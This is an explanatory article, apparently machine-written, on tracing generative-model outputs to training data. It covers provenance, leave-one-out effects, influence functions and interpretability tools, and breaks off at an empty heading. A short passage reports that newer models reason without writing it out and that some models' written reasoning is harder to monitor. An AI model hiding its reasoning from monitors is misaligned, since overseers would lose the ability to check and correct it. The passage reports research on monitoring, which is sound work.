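# Tracing the outputs of generative models to their training data, and whether it requires a new architecture

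## What it means to trace an output to its sources

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media after training on a large collection of examples. The provenance of an output is where it came from. The provenance of an encyclopedia article is easy to trace if the author listed the sources in footnotes. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT, and image models such as Stable Diffusion, have no such list. Training turns billions of examples into a single set of numbers, which the model uses to compute every output.

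People want to trace a model's output to its sources for different reasons, which require different kinds of evidence. A reader may want to check a fact, an engineer may want to find the bad data behind an error, and a painter may want to know whether a generated picture depended on her work.

### How training mixes the examples

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Developers first split the training texts into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given "Marie Curie was born in", the model outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes training as fitting the model to the training texts, adjusting it until they receive high probability.

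The adjustable numbers are the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For one token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the training text continues with "Warsaw" and the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; had the probability been 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, with one entry for each parameter. Training software computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way against it:

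θ′ = θ − ηg

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, g for the average gradient over the batch and η for the step size. The software repeats the step with each new batch until it has worked through the collection. This takes a long time because the collection usually contains between 100 billion and 100 trillion tokens of text, according to *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on uses of these models in physics. Developers then train the model further on dialogues and graded answers, which changes the same parameters again. Some attribution research, such as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), leaves out these later stages for simplicity.

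This procedure does not reserve parameters for particular examples. A sentence about Curie, a recipe and a page of tax law can each change the same parameter, in the same or opposite directions. Even with a log of every example's adjustments, an engineer could not undo one example's effect by subtracting its adjustments, because each batch's gradient depends on the parameter values left by earlier batches. Without one early example, every later step would have been slightly different.

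This sharing also makes the model useful. Aboulalaâ considers the alternative of a table that lists the passages in the collection and how often each occurs, and points out that it would give zero probability to any passage not in it. The table's entries would be easy to trace, because each could carry a page reference, but it could not write a new sentence. A neural network can write new sentences because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns from one context carries over to others.

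Diffusion models, the most common kind of image model, learn a different task in much the same way. The training software mixes an image with random noise in some proportion and has the network predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real noise, and the gradient steps follow as before. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps. A text prompt can steer each step if the training images had captions. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model trained on 500 photographs of cats, which turns fresh noise into an image of a cat that never existed. All 500 photographs adjusted the network that removed the noise, and the starting noise contained no copy of any of them.

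Critics often call generative models black boxes. Some models' parameters are public, and Meta lets people download those of Llama 2, but reading these numbers explains neither what computation a model performs nor which training examples shaped it. Loukides and O'Reilly (2023), in *Copyright, AI, and Provenance*, invite the novelist George R. R. Martin to search Llama 2's parameters for his books and predict that he will not succeed. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, cite earlier work in which commercial-scale image models produced near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. A picture can therefore be recoverable from the parameters even though nobody could find it by inspecting them, and Loukides and O'Reilly go too far when they deny that a model is a copy of its training data even in part.

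### Four kinds of provenance

Suppose someone types "Marie Curie was born in the city of" and a language model correctly outputs "Warsaw". The question of where the answer came from could mean four things, and each may lead to a different document.

The first is causal influence, which is how much the output would change if particular training data had been absent. A document can influence the output without mentioning Curie's birthplace. For example, *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), a history of early nuclear physics, describes how the Curies named polonium after Marie's native country, Poland. A model trained on that passage could associate her name with Poland, and so with the Polish city that appears most often in its other training texts. Nobody has run this test for Curie, but similar cases exist. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*,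 Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for the passages that most influenced a model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage was a biography of a different man, a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

A document supports an output if it states or entails what the output says. A page about the Curie museum in Warsaw supports the answer that Marie Curie was born in that city if it mentions that the museum occupies the house where she was born. The connection can take a step of reasoning. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, observe that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says so, or from one that says he was born in Honolulu. Support does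 not depend on the model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call support "corroborative" attribution and causal influence "contributive" attribution. They note that if a second model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it. Those documents need not have been in either model's training data, and could have been published after both models were trained.

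This matters for the citations that chatbots now attach to their answers. Todd Carpenter, who directs the American standards body NISO, complained in The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2026 that some tools generate a statement first and add citations afterwards. Such a citation may support the statement well, but it doesn't explain why the model produced it.

Similarity is closeness of an output to a training example, in words, in pixels or in the model's internal representation of them. Curie's elder sister Bronisława, a physician, was also born in Warsaw, and a sentence saying so would match the model's answer almost word for word without supporting its claim about Marie. It is more tempting to rely on resemblance with images, because support hardly applies to a picture and the eye finds matches quickly. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, separate "visual" analysis,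 which compares pictures, from "counterfactual" analysis, which tests what would have happened without the source. Their 2026 paper gives an example where the two produce different results. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose nearest match in the training set was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed the influence of everything by Jones and generated the image again from the same noise, it was largely unchanged.

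Finally, the data record documents what a model was trained on, with sources and licences. For the Curie answer, it might list an encyclopedia, with the date of the copy and the terms of use, but not the nuclear history, the museum page or the article on her sister. Such a record establishes that a text was available to the training procedure, but not whether it affected the answer. A missing record also makes it harder to search for causes, because only training data can have this kind of causal influence, and an outsider without the list does not know which documents to test.

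Chang and colleagues compared the first two kinds on 5,415 factual prompts, using a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training set. A standard keyword search, BM25, found a passage supporting the fact in its top ten results for about 85% of prompts, against about 52% for the researchers' own method, which compares gradients. They then trained the finished model for one extra step on each retrieved passage and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11% for the gradient method's passages and 0.83% for the keyword search's. This is indirect evidence about causal influence, because training on a passage again is different from leaving it out of the training set. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model normally learns a fact from the document that states it. The gap does seem to narrow with scale, since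 the gradient method more often picked out passages that stated the fact in larger models and in models trained for longer.

### The leave-one-out effect

Of the four kinds, causal influence is the hardest to establish, and most of the technical literature is about it. The standard definition imagines an experiment. Train a model on the full training set D. Remove one part, s, train again from the beginning, and compare. If f is the behaviour of interest, the leave-one-out effect of s is

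f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without s)

We can take f to be either the loss on the answer "Warsaw", which will nearly always shift slightly, or the answer itself. Worledge and colleagues argue that the answer itself deserves more attention, because a change in loss does not show whether the meaning changed. By their test, if the retrained model answered "Poland", the removed data contributed to the original answer, because "Poland" does not entail "Warsaw". If it answered "Warsaw, the Polish capital", the data did not contribute.

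The unit of training data is whatever the experimenter removes, such as one document or image, everything by one artist, or every photograph of one person. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists units ranging from single tokens to entire domains of text, though most research uses single examples. The choice of unit can determine the result. Suppose that two biographies in the training set both give Curie's birthplace, and that either would have been enough for the model to learn it. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both eliminates the answer. Real training sets may contain hundreds of such biographies. A zero therefore means only that the model would have produced the same output without that unit, given the rest of its training data. The unit may still have played a part in training.

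The comparison also has to hold everything else equal. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches are random, so two models trained on identical data will differ somewhat. In one of their 2024 tests, Dai and Gifford kept the starting values and the batches the same across runs, and replaced the removed image with a plain black one so that the order would not shift. For generated images, the experimenter must also reuse the same prompt and starting noise.

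The larger obstacle is the amount of computation, because each unit needs its own training run in addition to the run for the full model. For their 2026 paper, Dai and Gifford carried out the complete experiment on two sets of small images of handwritten digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024. They had to train 1,282 models, one for each omitted image and two on the full sets. For the language model that Chang and colleagues studied, the same experiment would take 365 million additional runs. Larger units, such as artists, require fewer runs, but a few hundred artists would still mean training a few hundred additional models.

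Training data attribution methods score training examples by their estimated contribution to a model's behaviour. Most are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished model that was not trained to support attribution. The best known are influence functions, which use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate the leave-one-out effect, or how the model would change if it were retrained without a given example. When feasible, researchers check such estimates by actually retraining the model. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024), which proposes a faster method for image models, calls retraining from scratch the "gold-standard" test.

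### Tracing sources and marking AI content

In debates about AI, "provenance" can also refer to which model generated an output, a meaning that is easy to confuse with the ones above. Labels and watermarks that mark a picture as AI-made are meant to identify its generator. *Where Did I Come From?*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, addresses a related problem it calls "origin attribution", which is to determine whether a particular model generated a given image. With a perfect solution, a newspaper could learn that a photograph was synthetic and which model had made it, but not whose photographs that model had learned from.

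Tracing an output to its sources raises two questions. The first is what anyone can establish after training, given the finished model and perhaps its training data. The second is what developers must build in beforehand, for example by training the model in separable parts or by having it look documents up. Loukides and O'Reilly recommended lookup in 2023, because a system that retrieves documents and places them in the prompt creates a link between the answer and those documents. They conceded that much of the "glue" in such an answer would still come from the model itself, and that it might be hard to work out how much each document had contributed.

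## Why a trained model's inner workings are hard to explain

Researchers who have a trained model's parameters can record every number the model computes while producing an answer, and can change any of those numbers to see what happens. But it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. The main tools for this, like most methods of training data attribution, analyze a model after it has been trained.

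A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, that every layer reads and adds to. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and there are 26 layers. Activations are the values the model computes for a particular prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt, while the parameters stay the same. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that outputs one activation.

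### Asking the model

The easiest way to investigate how a model reached an answer is to ask it. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and most chatbots will explain an answer on request. An explanation given afterwards is more output, and the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that it matches the computation behind the original answer. Steps written beforehand deserve more trust because they become part of the model's input and can affect the answer, but they can still leave out something that influenced it.

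In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave the company's model, Claude, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers had already found, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another test, they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared, but Claude wrote only the sentence.

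Someone reading only the text would miss such steps, and newer models seem to take more of them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

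### What the activations contain and what the model uses

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact about the input from a model's activations. To build a probe for Spanish, a researcher might run the model on a thousand sentences, half of them Spanish, and record the activation vector h at some layer for each sentence. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the Spanish sentences and negative for the rest. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations at that layer contain information about whether a sentence is Spanish. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, because the weights w belong to the probe and no later layer has to compute anything like w·h.

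In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the activation pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in fluent Spanish. A probe for Spanish could well have picked up this pattern, and a researcher might then have wrongly concluded that the pattern determines which language Claude writes in.

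### Scoring the words in a prompt

Other methods, called input attribution, score each word of a prompt, or each pixel of an image, by how much it contributed to the output. This differs from training data attribution, because a high score for the word "Curie" in a prompt does not identify where the model learned about her.

Some of these methods use gradients. They hold the parameters fixed and measure how fast the output changes as one part of the input changes slightly. Perturbation methods delete or mask that part and measure the difference. Both can overlook inputs that matter. Suppose a model rates the hostility of a review as

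min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

where x₁ is 1 if the review contains "awful" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "disgusting". If both words occur, the sum is 2 and the rating is 1. A slight change in x₁ leaves the rating at 1, so its gradient is zero. Deleting "awful" altogether also leaves the rating at 1, and the same goes for "disgusting". Each word scores zero, although the two together account for the whole rating. It is the problem of the two Curie biographies again, now inside a single prompt. Deleting words in groups would expose it, but a prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ possible groups.

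Deleting part of an input may also leave something unlike anything in the training set, such as a sentence with a missing word or a photograph with a grey square where the dog's head was. The output may then change because the input is strange, whether or not the missing part was important.

Researchers can make gradients less dependent on one prompt by averaging them over many, which is how Anthropic found its word patterns. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would shift the final layer, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. It explains that the gradient on a single prompt mixes a pattern's general tendency to produce a word with how that prompt uses the pattern. Three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in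 the text contribute gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and works mostly by discarding the groups that give poor readings.

### Splitting activations into features

Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, which makes them hard to interpret even though they look like the natural parts to study. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with each feature as a direction in the space of activations.

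A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The directions d are the same for every input, while the amounts z vary. There are many more directions than x has entries. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation while keeping nearly all the amounts at zero, through a penalty or a fixed limit. Researchers then read the texts that make a particular z large and name the feature accordingly, for example "legal terminology". An autoencoder is trained without the named human concepts that developers train a concept layer to match.

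If an autoencoder's features belonged to the model itself, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting values. For one with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. This seems less serious in light of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), which found that the recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Even these are not pure noise, since different runs find much the same low-dimensional regions,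 though they represent them with different sets of directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose underlying features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 random features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance in these activations, which would normally be considered a good result. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

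Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones on activations from Gemma 2 2B and other models. In the best-performing restricted version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version nearly matched the ordinary one on a test of whether short descriptions predict when a feature is active (0.87 against 0.90). It did slightly better on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak (0.73 against 0.72).

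This baseline is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions could not move, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. Yet these fixed directions still equalled the trained ones, at 0.70, on a test that picks the single feature that best matches a given concept. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such. But the results do mean that a feature with a convincing name and a good score may still not be one that the model uses.

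### Circuits, and why one network can have several

Explaining a model also requires showing how its components work together. A circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the task into finding the circuit and then explaining in human terms what each component does.

Researchers usually find a circuit by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts with different answers, say "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then repeat the second run with one component's activations copied from the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carries information that decides the answer. Early researchers found circuits by manual inspection. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), an automated system later rediscovered some known circuits by patching.

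To check a circuit, researchers can delete the rest of the network and count how often what remains gives a different answer from the whole. A count of zero looks conclusive, but a very small network is enough to show that it isn't. Take a network that says whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It has four neurons, each of which outputs the sum below, or zero if the sum is negative:

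h₁ = a − b
h₂ = b − a
h₃ = a + b
h₄ = a + b − 1

The network computes y = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄ and answers yes if y is above ¼.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

If we delete h₃ and h₄, y is ½ when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so all four answers stay the same. The remaining circuit compares the switches, with h₁ detecting when only a is on and h₂ detecting when only b is on. If we instead delete h₁ and h₂ and keep h₃ and h₄, y takes the same values and the answers again stay the same. But this circuit counts the switches that are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. Both circuits give the same answers as the full network, but they imply different explanations of how it works.

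Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons on the two-switch problem (XOR), tried every possible circuit in it, and found 85 that reproduced all the answers. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit that were consistent with the activations.

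Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. This test is stricter because it involves intervention. If a researcher changes a step in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change in the network, the two must still give the same answer. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

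These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations. But two different algorithms also both passed, which is harder to dismiss. The networks were tiny, but widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, though not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Large language models are too big to search exhaustively, so the problem might conceivably disappear at that scale. Méloux and colleagues reply, fairly, that anyone who thinks so should show why.

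Two equally accurate models can also differ inside. Suppose one training run produces a network with only h₁ and h₂, and another produces one with only h₃ and h₄. Both get all four cases right, so their test scores are identical. If both switches are set to ½, both neurons in the first network output zero and the answer is no. In the second network, h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0, so y is ½ and the answer is yes. An explanation of one model may therefore be wrong about another with the same score, and the difference may matter only for unusual inputs.

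### Testing partial explanations

A common reply is that an explanation need not be unique or complete to be useful, as long as it predicts what the model will do, including after someone alters the model. Méloux and colleagues describe one such exchange. Critics warned that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the model works. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

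Intervention can also rule out some explanations. In the four-neuron network, a researcher who measures y, rather than only the yes-or-no answer, will see y drop from 1 to ½ when either half is removed. The network was therefore using both halves, and each of the two circuits was only part of the explanation.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude about the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and in each case swapped the pattern of activity for "France" with the one for "China". Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could not have changed all four answers. When the researchers suppressed the word patterns altogether, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before. These patterns make up less than a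 tenth of the activity inside the model, so even a perfect reading of them would leave most of the computation unexplained.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested their explanations on a larger scale. They studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model then used the description to predict what the neuron would do. It distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to the description.

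In the next, harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that the second model had guessed from the description, token by token. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could have undone. That figure covers only the moments when a neuron is strongly active, but these matter most to the model's predictions. Switching off the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

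Nick Cammarata, one of the Goodfire researchers, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly, without untangling them first. In preliminary audits of another Qwen model, 2–4% of neuron behaviour was "not yet understood". Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and it is disputed, as the headline of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* suggests.

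The leading laboratories have mostly moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, uses the term to mean picking specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. OpenAI has turned to outsiders for some of this work. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Goodfire as one of four organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards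 and monitoring.

### From the computation to the data

Even if the more ambitious programme had succeeded, and a researcher could follow every step from "Marie Curie was born in the city of" to "Warsaw", those steps would not show which training examples were responsible. The account would identify the activations that represent Curie and the parameters that connect them to the city, and it would explain why the model did not answer "Paris". But those parameters could have reached their values through one encyclopedia article, or through hundreds of biographies that each moved them slightly, and the computation would be the same in either case. The complete five-line description of the four-neuron network also contains nothing about training examples. Its numbers were chosen by hand, but training on four examples or four million could have produced the same ones.

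Tracing a computation to its sources also requires the training data. Goodfire had this data in 2026 when, working with the research institute Ai2, it traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples. Ai2 makes its materials for the later stages of training fully open. With the data available, researchers can score training examples starting from either an answer or a single neuron inside the model.

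## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training example

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They date from the 1970s, when statisticians used them to find the data points that most affected a fitted line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. Many later attribution methods compute the same formula, or something close to it, for larger models.

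### Deriving the formula

Suppose there are n training examples, and L(z, θ) is the loss on example z when the parameters are θ. Assume that training has found θ̂, the parameters with the lowest average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

At θ̂ the gradient of R is zero. If it weren't, a small step against the gradient would lower the loss further.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the best parameters are those that minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/n has the same effect as adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n removes z. Let Δ be the resulting shift in the best parameters. The gradient, written ∇, must be zero at the new minimum too:

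∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If Δ is small, the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term is about εg_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂. That gradient also changes a little over the distance Δ, but ε times a small change is small enough to ignore. This leaves HΔ + εg_z ≈ 0, so

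Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_z

Giving z extra weight moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss on z, and H⁻¹ scales this movement according to the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The parameters move less in directions of high curvature, where even a small step would raise the loss on other examples, and further in flat directions.

The last step carries the shift over to a query q, such as the answer "Warsaw" to the prompt about Marie Curie's birthplace. A small shift changes the query's loss by g_q·Δ, where g_q is the gradient of that loss. Removing z therefore changes the query's loss by about

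(1/n) × g_qᵀH⁻¹g_z

This is the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. A positive result means removing z would raise the loss, so z made the answer more likely. If f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, the result estimates the leave-one-out effect directly.

Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. Koh and Liang report how extra weight on z changes the loss, so their formula starts with a minus sign and helpful examples get negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. Some papers also describe the effect of adding an example instead of removing one, as Anthropic does when it explains influence as what would change if the training set contained another copy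 of the example. Within the approximation, adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects.

### A worked example

For example, a model with a single parameter θ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the squared loss (θ − x)², the best θ is their mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the true shift in θ is −2.

To apply the formula, we need the gradient of the loss on 10, which is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the Hessian. The second derivative of the loss is 2 for every number, so H is 2. With ε = −1/4,

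Δ ≈ −(−1/4) × (−12) / 2 = −1.5

The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature contributed by the 10. This curvature produces the small change in z's own gradient that the derivation ignored. Removing the 10 removes a quarter of the curvature, which leaves 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 instead of 2 gives the correct shift of −2.

For a mean of n numbers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true shift, which is three quarters for the four numbers here and 99.9999% for a million. The error therefore hardly matters when removing one document from a large collection, but it does matter when the unit removed is a large part of the collection. Removing 3 and 10 together moves the mean by −2.5, but their separate estimates add up to −1.25, half the true shift.

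Using the estimated shift to predict the change in a query's loss can introduce another error. Suppose the query is the number 3. Its loss is (4 − 3)² = 1 and its gradient is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3. That would make the loss −2, but a square can't be negative. The true loss is 1 both before and after, because the mean actually moves from 4 to 2. The formula treats the loss as a straight line, so it is reliable only for small shifts.

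With more data, the steps are usually small enough for the estimate to be accurate. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 images with the largest scores for one test image and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

They also found that a training image's similarity to a test image does not always predict its influence. In a classifier that distinguished ones from sevens, some training images of sevens made the model less likely to recognise a particular seven. Comparing pixels would have missed this, since it counts every image with the same label as helpful. In a network that distinguished dogs from fish, a photograph of a dog was among the training images that most helped it recognise a fish.

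Influence scores can help identify the training examples behind a model's error. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from a training set of about 20,000 diabetic patients. Three of the four who remained had been readmitted to hospital within a month, and the model trained on this data wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. When they scored the training set for one of these errors, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

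### How large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that removing the example changes the parameters only slightly. The first two are usually false for large networks. Developers generally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, because continuing costs money and can cause overfitting. The gradient of R is then nonzero, and the best parameters differ from the current ones for reasons unrelated to z.

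The Hessian often has no inverse. Suppose a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two parameters, a + b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the predictions, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula has to divide by zero. Networks with more parameters than training examples have many such directions. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative, and the formula then moves the parameters in the wrong direction.

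To repair the formula, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature. They also add a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. With λ = 0.01, the formula divides by 0.01 instead of zero in a flat direction, and by 2.01 instead of 2 in a steep one. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², which grows as the parameters move away from their trained values θ̂, so it makes the predicted effects smaller. In the worked example, a λ of 2 would halve the estimate to −0.75.

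Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why the repaired formula often disagrees with leave-one-out retraining. They divided the disagreement into five parts, three of which come from computing a different quantity:

- Retraining starts from the initial random parameters, whereas the formula describes a shift from the finished ones. A network with many good solutions may arrive at another one.
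- Damping keeps the parameters close to their finished values.
- If training stopped early, continuing it without z changes the model largely because it trains for longer.

The other two parts are calculation errors, one from the straight-line approximation and one from inverting the Hessian only roughly. The three differences accounted for most of the disagreement across tasks ranging from simple regression to a two-layer language model.

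Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the repaired formula does estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, they start from the finished model and raise the loss on z, while penalising any change in the model's predictions on the training set and any movement of the parameters. They tested five networks on handwritten digits, removing 20 images from each, one at a time. This table gives the correlation between the formula's prediction and the measured change in test loss:

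| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals give only a rough correlation, and the researchers picked the images at random, so most of the effects were probably tiny. Even so, the correlation is much higher in the last column than in the other two. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small network, but they started retraining from its trained parameters and tested the 100 most influential images.

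Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal response, which is not what people had assumed they estimate. They argue that the proximal response is still good for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. This is convincing for an engineer looking for bad data, but the proximal response is less helpful to a painter who asks whether a generated picture depended on her work. She wants to know how a model that never saw her paintings would behave, whereas the proximal response holds the model's other predictions close to their current values, including any that her paintings helped to shape.

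Retraining isn't a perfect standard either. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the results of retraining depend heavily on the randomness of training and can miss the effects of groups of examples. Some newer methods avoid part of the problem by replaying the training run step by step.

Tests on language models have raised further doubts. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, and argued that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

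### Approximating the curvature

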